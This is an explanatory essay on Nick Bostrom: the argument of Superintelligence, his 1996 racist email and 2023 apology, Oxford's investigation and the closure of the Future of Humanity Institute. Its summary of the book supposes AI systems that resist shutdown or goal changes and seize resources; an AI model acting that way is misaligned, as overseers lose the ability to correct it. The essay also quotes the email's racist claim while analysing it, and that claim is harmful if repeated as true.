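# How Nick Bostrom's 2023 email apology and the 2024 closure of the Future of Humanity Institute affected his work on AI risk

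## Bostrom, his book and his institute before 2023

Nick Bostrom, born in Sweden in 1973, is a philosopher best known for arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about human extinction if people build it carelessly. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford, which he directed until the university closed it in April 2024. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* became a New York Times bestseller. In January 2023 he published an apology for a racist email he had sent to an internet mailing list in 1996. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and cleared him that August.

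The effect of those events on Bostrom's work on AI risk depends on the state of that work beforehand. By the end of 2022, he had a long publication record and a well-known argument that anyone could examine without him. His institute had already lost a good part of its staff.

### From the Extropians list to AI

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, then philosophy and physics at Stockholm, and moved to London in 1996. There he wrote a master's thesis in computational neuroscience and began a doctorate at the London School of Economics. His doctoral work centred on the doomsday argument, an attempt to estimate from probability theory how long human civilisation is likely to last.

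In the same year he joined the Extropians list, a mailing list run by the Californian Extropy Institute for people interested in future technology and human enhancement. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes Extropianism as a libertarian strain of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. Its followers hoped to abolish disease and even death, perhaps by genetic modification or by uploading minds into computers. They wanted artificial superintelligence to help achieve this, so Bostrom first encountered the idea among people who were mostly looking forward to it. Among them were Anders Sandberg and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who later worked at FHI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the most prominent writers on AI risk and later wrote a paper with Bostrom.

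In 1997 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was less libertarian than the Extropians and more academic in tone. He taught at Yale from 2000 to 2002, came to Oxford on a research fellowship in 2003 and became a professor there in 2008. Much of his writing in these years defended human enhancement. In a 2006 paper, he and the philosopher Toby Ord set out the reversal test. Under this test, someone who opposes both raising and lowering a human trait such as intelligence should explain why the present level is the best one. Without such an explanation, the objection to raising it looks like a bias towards the status quo.

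Transhumanism also led Bostrom to existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter on Bostrom and FHI, he was writing by 2001 that nanotechnology and machine intelligence might stop humanity from reaching a transhuman future. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he argued that anyone who wants to maximise the total good should care far more about lowering the risk of extinction than about speeding up progress. He reasoned that the universe holds enough resources for a vast number of worthwhile lives, so every year's delay in using them is a large loss, but extinction would forfeit all of those lives.

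Bostrom was already writing about AI in 1998, when he published *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, but it became a larger part of the work around 2010. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he admits is not unbiased, Sandberg (2024) says the institute wound down its enhancement work because AI and existential risk looked more urgent and because the academic debate on enhancement had settled into fixed positions. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*.

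After *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote about openness in AI development (2017) and the possibility that some future technology would devastate civilisation by default (2019). He and the researcher Carl Shulman then turned to the moral status of digital minds. By 2022, eight years after the book came out, he had largely moved on to other questions.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

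By superintelligence Bostrom means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He considers several routes to it, among them emulated human brains, brain-machine interfaces and genetic enhancement (critics later took up his pages on genetic selection). He settles on AI as the most plausible, since people can copy and edit software and can keep adding memory and processing power. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book closely enough for a reader to reconstruct the main argument:

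1. Machines may come to exceed human intelligence in virtually every domain. This premise is empirical.
2. The climb from roughly human level to far above it may be fast, and one project may pull far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. This is an empirical matter too, but with so little data it rests heavily on Bostrom's judgement.
3. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently (the orthogonality thesis). This premise is conceptual.
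4. Most final goals give an agent reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown (the instrumental convergence thesis). This is conceptual for anything that pursues goals, though whether future AI systems will pursue goals in that way is an empirical question.
5. People will find it hard to give a superintelligence goals that are safe for it to pursue. This rests on judgement.

If all five hold, a superintelligence could easily end up with the wrong goals, and it would have the means to pursue them and a reason to resist correction. The result could be a catastrophe as severe as human extinction.

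The labels matter because each kind of claim can fail for a different reason. A conceptual claim fails if its reasoning is flawed, and an empirical claim fails if the facts contradict it. Readers have little reason to ask how good Bostrom's judgement is unless the argument rests on it.

Bostrom was careful about predicting when superintelligent machines would arrive. He drew on surveys of experts and concluded that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, but could also arrive much earlier or much later. In 2015, people often replied that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. That objection is much weaker after the growth of AI capabilities in the 2020s, which Sandberg treats as a partial vindication of FHI's early interest.

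The premise about speed is more contested. Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of growth = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. Human developers supply the effort at first, but the system supplies most of it after a crossover point. If the effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, each gain speeds up the next and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. Predicting which kind of growth will occur therefore requires an assumption about how recalcitrance changes, which the formula doesn't include.

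Brundage collects objections to this point from three critics. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit machines as it does humans, and pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. The economist Robin Hanson denied that a single project could outpace the rest of the world, because intelligence is a collection of many good mental tools and there is no one place to improve it. Brundage, who was otherwise persuaded, thought Bostrom had hardly settled the matter. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and fix mistakes, which considerably weakens the conclusion but doesn't affect the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses.

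The orthogonality thesis follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Under that definition, being intelligent does not determine what an agent's goals are. Brundage gives the example of a person with Einstein's intellect whose only final aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would be very odd, but the idea is not contradictory. Bostrom adds caveats, and the thesis concerns only what is possible. It implies that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be good, but provides no probability that any particular machine will be bad.

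Instrumental convergence is the idea that AIs with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same means. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI's task is to raise the output of a paperclip factory. It has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would lead to fewer paperclips. It also has a reason to seek more intelligence, better technology and more raw materials, because these would help it make more paperclips and its goal sets no upper limit. Almost any other open-ended goal would give an AI the same reasons, even without malice.

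All this assumes an agent with goals, and one of the better challenges to that assumption came from inside FHI, in Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler argued that many uses of very capable AI have little need for an agent-like system, and that a collection of specialised services could deliver much of the benefit with less of the danger. His objection is about how widely instrumental convergence will apply in practice, not about its logic.

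On the difficulty of choosing safe goals, Bostrom worries that a machine would do what people asked for rather than what they wished they had asked for. In an example from the FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong, an AI told to keep people safe and happy might seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. Bostrom considers a series of remedies, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions, and finds most of the intuitive ones surprisingly dangerous. His findings are good evidence that the problem is hard, but they can't show that nobody will solve it, so this step of his argument still depends on judgement.

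Little of this was new in 2014. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom did not intend the book to be deeply original, and that his contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. In 2008, for example, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had published a paper on the basic drives of AI systems. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman praised the book. But Bostrom also had serious opponents long before anyone outside the Extropians list was discussing his email. Many prominent AI researchers thought the book's premises implausible or a distraction, and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

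### Effective altruism and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, an early FHI researcher, and the philosopher William MacAskill started it in Oxford around 2009, focusing at first on global poverty. Ord had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a careless donor can lose 99% of the good the money might have done.

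Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in whose house Bostrom and Sandberg both lodged, and *Astronomical Waste* did much to shape it. People who accept longtermism and look for the most effective ways to do good tend to focus on existential risk, as much of the effective altruism movement did during the 2010s. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up FHI's ideas about the future, and FHI in turn began choosing research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna fund along effective altruist lines, became FHI's most important donor.

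### The institute

In 2005, James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, at the time the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it launched Bostrom's institute, FHI, with initial funding for three years. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2024 magazine article, repeats an institute legend that Oxford had seated Bostrom and Martin together at a donors' dinner.

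For several years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director. Money was tight, and it shaped the research. Staff took on a European Union project on cognitive enhancement and later a study of risk models for Amlin, a reinsurance company, partly to pay the bills. The success of *Superintelligence* changed that. The larger grants, as Sandberg's history and Bostrom's CV record them, were these:

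| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford, core funding | 2006–2012 | £1.3m |
| The same school, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m |
| European Research Council | 2015–2020 | £1.5m |
| Leverhulme Trust | 2016–2026 | £2.0m |
| Open Philanthropy | from 2017 | £1.6m |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | from 2018 | up to £13.3m |

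The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). The donors committed only £6 million up front. They earmarked the rest for recruiting staff, so FHI could use the full sum only if it was free to hire.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) grew by a third in 2016 alone, according to its *Annual Review 2016* (2016). Just before the pandemic it reached around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. It had researchers in technical AI safety and biosecurity, a two-year programme for young scholars, and an AI governance group under the political scientist Allan Dafoe that became its largest team.

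FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its contracts and through which its grants had to pass. In the early years, faculty members from outside FHI also sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg recalls having to hire people whose work they would recognise as academic. FHI came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers, but it needed the faculty's permission to recruit anyone.

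In 2020 the Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, Ough reports, FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level. That summer FHI staff were travelling to and from the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to longtermist causes. His business collapsed in the autumn amid a fraud that had lost its customers large sums. The scandal damaged the reputations of effective altruism and FHI a few months before Oxford had to deal with Bostrom's email.

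## The 1996 email, the 2023 apology and Oxford's investigation

Bostrom wrote the one-paragraph email in August 1996, when he was 23 and a student at the London School of Economics. He explained at the time what he meant by it, and since 2023 people have mostly argued about how much of it he has taken back.

### The thread on the Extropians list

The email was part of an argument about how to present Extropian ideas to the public. David Musick, another member of the Extropians list, had presented them very bluntly in a public discussion on the website HotWired. Max More (1996), the president of the Extropy Institute, told the list that he appreciated what Musick was saying, but that Musick's way of saying it was bound to put up "mental barriers". Readers were again accusing the Extropians of being a cult.

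On 22 August, Musick (1996) defended himself in *Offending People's Minds*. He wrote that he had meant Extropians should sometimes state an idea with no sugar coating, so that listeners would argue with it rather than believe or ignore it. He had not meant that they should insult people or ridicule their beliefs, which he said usually closes minds.

Bostrom replied in *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996) that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and that the more counterintuitive and repugnant a logically correct statement was, the more it appealed to him. He gave the example "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true.

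He then explained why he had begun to doubt that such sentences worked. He expected people to think he was a racist who disliked Black people and thought it fair to treat them badly, and he denied both. He said he meant that, from what he had read, he thought Black people probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, and that IQ correlated highly with what people normally mean by smart and stupid. He acknowledged that he might be wrong about the facts. But he thought most people would hear hatred, and he wrote out the sentence he thought they would hear, which included a racial slur. He ended by telling Musick that it was laudable to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", but that doing so might bring "some personal damage".

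Bostrom wrote the slur in a sentence illustrating how he thought others would misunderstand him. Philosophers call this mentioning a word rather than using it, but he later condemned it anyway. In the email, he made a claim about averages without saying what caused the difference, and he did not mention genes, eugenics or policy.

Some list members objected straight away. Sarah Marr (1996) replied that Bostrom was not being objective at all, because "stupid" is a highly emotive word and nobody could expect people to hear it neutrally. She also worried about damage to Extropianism as a whole, and not just to the person speaking. Fred Moulton (1996) thought it at best confusing to use the sentence as an example of a "truth", and suggested that people who wanted offensive truths should choose examples about themselves. (The archived copy of Bostrom's email carries the date 24 August, but both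 replies carry the date 23 August, so he probably sent it that day from a computer with the wrong date.)

When another member, Sunah Cherwin, pointed out that he could pick precisely the word he wanted, Bostrom replied on 26 August that emotionally contaminated words had replaced arguments, and that he would hate to reward this by giving up "the most expressive part" of his language. On 30 August he wrote that a group made up of himself, his correspondent and everyone with an IQ below 85 would be stupid, but that neither of them would feel any worse for it. He suggested that readers had perhaps taken a statement about Black people on average for one about all Black people. Eric Watt Forste (1996), who quoted this message in his reply, told him that anyone who insisted on speaking in ways that were easy to misinterpret would get trouble, and doubted that the project was worth it.

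In 2023 Bostrom wrote that he had apologised for the email within 24 hours of sending it. The first news reports and Ough's later accounts attribute this statement to him, but none quotes an apology. He may well have done so, but a week later he was still explaining and defending the sentence about Black people, so any apology at the time was probably for the slur or the offence he had caused, not for what the sentence claimed.

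### How the email came to light

Émile Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's fiercest critics, found the email in 2022 while preparing a series of articles on longtermism and eugenics. Torres describes the discovery in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023). Torres at first wondered whether the email was authentic and wrote to everyone who had taken part in the thread, one of whom confirmed that Bostrom had written it. Torres also wrote to Anders Sandberg, an acquaintance from conferences on existential risk, who replied that the email was probably genuine and then apparently warned Bostrom.

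Bostrom decided to publish the email first, posting it on his website with an apology in a document dated 9 January 2023. He explained that he had "caught wind" of somebody searching the archive for embarrassing material. Torres had been writing an article that treated the email as background, but after Bostrom's document appeared, the email became the article's opening. Truthdig published the article on 23 January. Torres thought the apology had done more to publicise longtermism's connection with such ideas than the planned article would have.

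Bostrom did not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted the document there for him. Habiba Banu (2023), in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes that Bostrom posted the apology on 9 January and that Sandberg linked to it on 11 January. Ough dates Sandberg's post to 9 January, both in his article and in his later chapter. Banu is more likely to be right because she wrote within days of the events, linked to Sandberg's thread and distinguished the two dates, whereas Ough wrote more than a year later and gives only the date on the document. The apology may therefore have been on Bostrom's website for two days with few people noticing it.

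Sandberg defended Bostrom, writing that the email did not represent Bostrom's views or behaviour as he had seen them over 25 years, and that it had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as offensive then. The 1996 thread gives limited support to Sandberg's point about context. Marr and Moulton objected at once, but mainly to the email's wording, its choice of example and the harm it might do the movement, and neither wrote that the email's claim was racist.

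The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* was among the first news reports. It included a statement from the university and noted that Bostrom had reprinted the slur uncensored and had not explicitly apologised for the substance of his remarks about IQ. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the message to a 2002 passage in which he had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the existential risks. Critics later developed this connection. The Oxford Blue, a student paper, described the emails as leaked, although Bostrom had released the message himself. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in Oxford's other student paper, Cherwell, quoted most of the message and interviewed students. All these reports introduced Bostrom by his work on AI or existential risk, so many readers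 probably learned of the work and the email at the same time.

### What Bostrom wrote in the apology

Bostrom opens *Apology for an Old Email* by describing the mailing list rather than addressing the people he had offended. He says the list was unmoderated, with occasional interesting ideas among a lot of silly, mistaken or offensive material, and admits that he contributed some of each. He thinks it would have been best if all of it had been "buried and forgotten". But he feared that someone would use the most offensive parts in "smear campaigns", so he wanted to make the worst of his own contributions public himself. Banu called this opening defensive and cowardly. Torres thought it showed that Bostrom was worried about public relations rather than morality.

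After reprinting the email, Bostrom calls it disgusting, says that it does not accurately represent his views "then or now", and describes the use of the slur as repulsive. He repeats the apology he says he made in 1996, this time "unreservedly", and rejects the email "utterly", without making any exceptions.

He then says that provocative styles of communication have a place, "but not like this!" He thinks it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care produces unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity", and calls this a moral travesty that people should not play down. He says he has given many thousands of pounds to organisations fighting the problem and names six, including GiveDirectly, the Iodine Global Network and the Black Health Alliance. He does not say which groups he has in mind, but because the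 passage comes straight after the email, it reads naturally as an account of why average differences between racial groups might exist.

The next short passage, which caused more trouble than anything else in the document, is about whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive ability. He writes that this is not his area of expertise and that he has no particular interest in it. He leaves it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genetic or epigenetic factors play any role "in addition to environmental factors". (Epigenetic factors affect how genes work without changing the genes themselves.) He therefore assumes that the environment matters, and neither affirms nor denies that genes do.

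The last and longest part of the apology is about eugenics, which Bostrom had not mentioned in 1996. He may have expected the subject to come up, since Torres was writing about it. He asks himself whether he supports eugenics and answers "No, not as the term is commonly understood", acknowledging that some of the worst atrocities of the last century were carried out in its name. He adds that some bioethicists use the word much more broadly, to include letting IVF parents screen their embryos for genetic conditions, an established practice in Britain and the United States. He would favour some practices covered by this broader sense and oppose others. He generally supports wide parental choice, including some choices that would count as enhancement rather than treatment. He lists several of his publications on enhancement, including the paper on the reversal test, and ends by asking people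 to engage open-mindedly with the arguments instead of name-calling.

None of this was a change of position. But Bostrom defended some forms of genetic selection a few lines after refusing to rule out genetic differences between groups, which made it easy for hostile readers to connect the two, even though parental choice about embryos is a different matter from a claim about racial averages.

### Did he withdraw the claim, or only the wording?

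Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that average IQ scores differ between groups, that people in the lower-scoring group are less intelligent, and that genes cause the difference. The email came two years after Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray's book *The Bell Curve* had started a public fight over all three. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Linkpost: Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* (2023), a psychology professor recalled that the American Psychological Association had appointed a committee in response. By the professor's account, the committee reported in 1996 that average differences between groups were well established but that the reasons for them were not yet clear. Banu stressed that cultural factors affect test scores, that global IQ databases are a poor basis for conclusions, and that differences in environment explain differences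 in attainment much better. Torres wrote that there is no evidence of genetically based differences between groups.

Here is how Bostrom dealt in 2023 with each thing he had written in 1996:

| In the 1996 email | In the 2023 apology |
|---|---|
| The slur | Called it repulsive and apologised |
| A liking for repugnant but correct statements | Said that provocative styles have a place, but not this one |
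| The sentence that Black people are more stupid than white people | Rejected the email as a whole, with no separate comment on the sentence |
| The belief that Black people probably have a lower average IQ | Made no direct comment; said that unequal conditions sometimes cause disparities in cognitive capacity |
| Nothing about genes | Left the question to others |

Readers who think he withdrew the claim can point out that he completely repudiated the whole email, not just a phrase in it. Most of the email is an assertion about Black people's intelligence and an explanation of that assertion, so a complete repudiation would seem to cover both. His silence on genetics does not reinstate the claim, because the claim was not about genetics. One commenter under Banu's post thought that Bostrom had plainly disavowed the email and was right not to pretend to believe that there are definitely no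 racial differences in intelligence. On this view, the passage people found most suspicious was an honest admission by a philosopher with no training in the subject that he did not know.

The other reading is that Bostrom apologised for the email's wording but not for its claim. The particular faults he named were the slur and the manner. In the passage on his actual views, where it would have been natural to say that the sentence was false, he wrote that disparities in cognitive capacity sometimes exist and are unfair. Torres found it difficult to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believed white people to be more intelligent than Black people, and cited his later writings as further evidence. A commenter on the *Linkpost* thread who was on Bostrom's side also wrote that he had apologised for his offensive wording "and nothing more". The commenter approved, believing Bostrom had nothing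 else to apologise for.

The phrase "then or now" is also puzzling. In 1996 Bostrom said he thought the sentence was true, restated it in terms of average IQ and defended it for a week, so it is hard to see how the email could have misrepresented his views at the time. Possibly he was showing off and believed less than he wrote. Or by "my views" he may have meant his attitude towards Black people, which he had already said in 1996 was not hostile. In that case, he could sincerely repudiate the email and still believe what he had written about average IQ.

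The apology therefore leaves unclear what Bostrom believes about average IQ. He disowned the email in the broadest terms but never said that its claim was false, though he could have done so in one more sentence. That omission justifies criticism and some suspicion, but it is weak evidence that he holds the belief, particularly since he had just said that the email does not represent him. The record is clearer on genes, and Torres overstates it. Torres describes Murray's view as being that Black people are less intelligent than white people for genetic reasons, and writes that Bostrom expressed exactly this view in the email. Bostrom had not mentioned a cause. Torres is right, however, that the apology leaves the genetic explanation open.

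For some critics, the distinction between the email's claim and its wording mattered little. The Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* quotes the sociologist Linsey McGoey, who argued that the main problem was the email's underlying worldview, in which spurious connections between IQ and intelligence were used to support racist assumptions. Torres argued that someone making a good apology shows that they understand the wrong, expresses remorse, and takes concrete steps to put things right. Bostrom had expressed remorse and mentioned his donations, but he said almost nothing about why the email would hurt Black readers. Torres also doubted his remorse, because Bostrom had updated his website to say that the world sometimes seems a conspiracy to distract us from what is important, at times by buzzing around our ears like "bloodthirsty mosquitos". Torres took the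 mosquitos to be Bostrom's critics, which is plausible given the timing, though the remark names nobody.

### Oxford's investigation

While Oxford and its Faculty of Philosophy were still investigating the matter, a university spokesperson told The Daily Beast that Oxford condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed. The spokesperson said that neither the content nor the language was in line with the university's commitment to diversity and equality.

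The faculty published its own statement on 13 January, which Cherwell reprinted. The Faculty Board affirmed academic freedom of speech and said that it does not moderate its members' opinions, but that it expects certain standards of behaviour and that there is "no room for hate speech" in the faculty. It then rejected the views that had come to light in "a faculty member's historic email and their recent apology", along with the language he had originally used to express them. The board evidently thought that the apology also contained views it should reject, which puts it closer to Torres's reading than to that of Bostrom's defenders.

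The chair of the board sent the same statement to all philosophy students, with details of welfare support and a plan for a meeting about racial equity later in the term. The two students Cherwell interviewed seemed to need more than that. Joyce Ekakoro, a philosophy, politics and economics student, said that the email had "tainted" her time at Oxford and hoped that the university would act. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a classics student who described herself as a Black philosophy student, felt that the department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

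According to Ough, the university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. Ough was told that when Bostrom's staff asked the university what was going to happen, it refused to discuss the matter with them, saying this was something for the director. Ough's reporting draws heavily on interviews with former FHI staff. Neither of Oxford's January statements mentions a suspension, and the university answered Ough's detailed questions only with a general statement about the institute's closure. Ough does not give the date the suspension began, but if it was soon after the investigation opened, it lasted about seven months.

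The outcome of Oxford's investigation came on 10 August 2023. The finding is known from extracts that Bostrom added to the end of his apology, and Ough quotes lines from the same passage. The university told Bostrom that it did not consider him to be a racist or to hold racist views, and that it considered his January apology sincere. It also described his acknowledgement of the distress he had caused and his appreciation of the care that people had put into the process as "genuine and sincere". It was encouraged that he had begun "a journey of deep and meaningful reflection", which included educating himself.

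This is a clear finding in his favour from a university that had publicly condemned the email and had no obvious reason to flatter him. It probably rests on more than the January document, which didn't mention the distress he had caused. He must have acknowledged that distress later, presumably to the investigators. That also makes the finding easier to reconcile with the Faculty Board's statement, because he had months to explain himself after writing what the board judged.

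Even so, the extracts address only part of the dispute. In them, the university does not say whether Bostrom still believed that Black people have a lower average IQ. He may have persuaded the investigators that he did not, or he may have held some version of the belief that they did not count as racist. The extracts also do not cover how the investigators reached their conclusion, whether he had broken any rule, or whether the university attached conditions to his return. Some of this may be in the words he left out or in the rest of the letter. Because he chose the extracts, they are better evidence of what the university said in his favour than of everything it said.

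They also contain nothing about his research. The investigators were dealing with an email and an apology, and there is no sign that they considered his papers on enhancement or the argument of *Superintelligence*. Oxford cleared Bostrom over his views and his sincerity, but it did not investigate his work on AI risk and so did not clear it. The findings are not evidence about whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off, and adverse findings would not have been either.

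Ough reports that Bostrom returned to his official duties. The faculty had lifted its freeze on FHI's hiring only occasionally since 2020, and the institute closed eight months after his return.

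## Why Oxford closed the institute, and whether the email played a part

Oxford has never publicly given a specific reason for closing the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute had been shrinking since 2020, so although it closed soon after Bostrom's return, the timing alone doesn't show that the closure was a delayed punishment for the email. Former staff, Bostrom and his critics have offered their own explanations, several of which could be true together.

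### The decline from 2018 to 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the Faculty of Philosophy; several FHI staff later say that relations worsened from then on |
| 2019 | FHI staff list administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze, among the threats to the institute |
| Late 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | The AI governance team leaves Oxford, and in August the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns |
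| June 2022 | Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs, leaves; staff numbers are back to their 2017 level |
| November 2022 | FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapses |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the email and his apology; Oxford opens its investigation |
| August 2023 | Oxford clears Bostrom, and he returns from suspension |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining staff's contracts |
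| March 2024 | A university IT worker tells the researcher Lewis Hammond that FHI is closing and asks for his computer |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

The dates of the freeze, the decision on contracts and the closure come from the statement the Future of Humanity Institute left on its website. Most of the other dates come from Ough, although he puts the fall of FTX in October 2022, a month too early.

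In 2019, FHI staff used a private shared document to suggest dangers to the institute and vote on them, an FHI veteran told Ough. One suggestion, that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents, got ten votes. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. The freeze came as a shock to FHI a year later, though some of its staff had considered the possibility.

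A hiring freeze could shrink FHI without the faculty dismissing anyone, because the institute hired people on short contracts. Sandberg says these usually ran for two or three years, since firing people at Oxford is close to impossible, and that FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of those hired. At that rate, an institute of 40 people that hired nobody new would have about 12 left within three years (40 × 0.3).

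The real decline was less regular. The AI governance team left together, some senior researchers stayed throughout, and the faculty occasionally agreed to a hire. Still, any three-year contract FHI signed just before the freeze would have run out in late 2023, when the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI was heading for a crisis around then whether or not anyone found the email.

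Much of the £13.3 million that donors had offered FHI in 2018 remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's limited capacity for hiring and then to the freeze. The ban on hiring therefore probably did more harm than the ban on fundraising. By 2022 FHI could no longer update its own website. Singh, who had sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that June, and the faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. Hammond said that FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death". All of this happened before Bostrom's apology.

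### Faculty bureaucracy

Bostrom and Sandberg put much of the blame on the faculty's administration. Sandberg describes the last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best-known example is a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at FHI, also blamed the university: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." In an online discussion of Sandberg's report, Flynn confirmed that he had dealt with the 308 emails himself and that the figure was no exaggeration.

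The delays also affected research. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit of FHI led a forecasting project that he wanted to extend worldwide so that it could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money. But Kulveit would have spent part of it on outside software engineers, and the university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the extension never happened. Bostrom told Ough that by 2019 or 2020 new rules and procedures were throwing "sand into the gears", and that he wished he had shut FHI down then.

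These accounts are good evidence that Oxford was slow, but not that it was trying to harm FHI. Every former staff member Ough spoke to believed that the faculty had designed measures such as the freeze to throttle the institute's work. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared a building with FHI from 2021, suspected personal grudges, and an FHI alumnus wondered about jealousy, but these were only impressions. Timpson declined to comment.

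The faculty has stayed silent, so nearly all the testimony comes from people who lost out from its decisions, but part of its case is easy to reconstruct. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, according to Ough, and its short contracts meant that the faculty's administrators constantly had appointments to process. Sandberg himself acknowledges that the administrators' capacity was limited even before the freeze. A faculty in that position might stop an institute from hiring simply because it could not handle the work.

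### FHI's neglect of the university

Sandberg blames FHI as well as Oxford. In the section of his report headed "Where we failed", he writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and social ties to form a stable relationship with its faculty. He says it also made serious missteps several times because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept the informal structure of a small group for too long as it grew. Sandberg was a loyal colleague with reason to blame Oxford alone, so his admissions are more persuasive than the same criticisms from an opponent would be.

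Ough heard about many small offences. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Such offences would not normally threaten a research institute, but they gave FHI a reputation for being difficult. FHI then asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly to this. The faculty may have thought FHI was using a funder to bypass it.

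The best evidence from the time about FHI's management is Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021. Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, had designed and led FHI's two-year programme for young researchers. He addressed the letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some of the institute's allies. Ough, who has read it, describes its tone as gentle and its complaint as serious. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that he delegated badly, was little inclined to communicate with staff, and harmed the institute by putting his own research ahead of its relationship with the university.

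Cotton-Barratt wrote the letter 17 months before the apology, so the scandal cannot have influenced his judgement, although nearly a year of the freeze may have. Someone else passed the letter on, and it reached the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year. If he is right, what the faculty learned about his management in 2021 harmed FHI's position.

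Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an early administrator of FHI who later helped start a similar centre at Cambridge, is harsher. When another commenter on Sandberg's report asked whether the cause was Oxford's fear for its reputation, jealousy, or "garden variety incompetence", Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship with the faculty was probably the biggest single contributor. He had dealt with the faculty for four years and thought he had partly rescued the relationship in that time. He also objected that FHI praised staff for working absurd hours instead of repairing what he called a "clearly dysfunctional situation". His first-hand knowledge is of the institute's earlier years, so he can show that the trouble started early, but not why the faculty acted as it did in 2020 or 2023.

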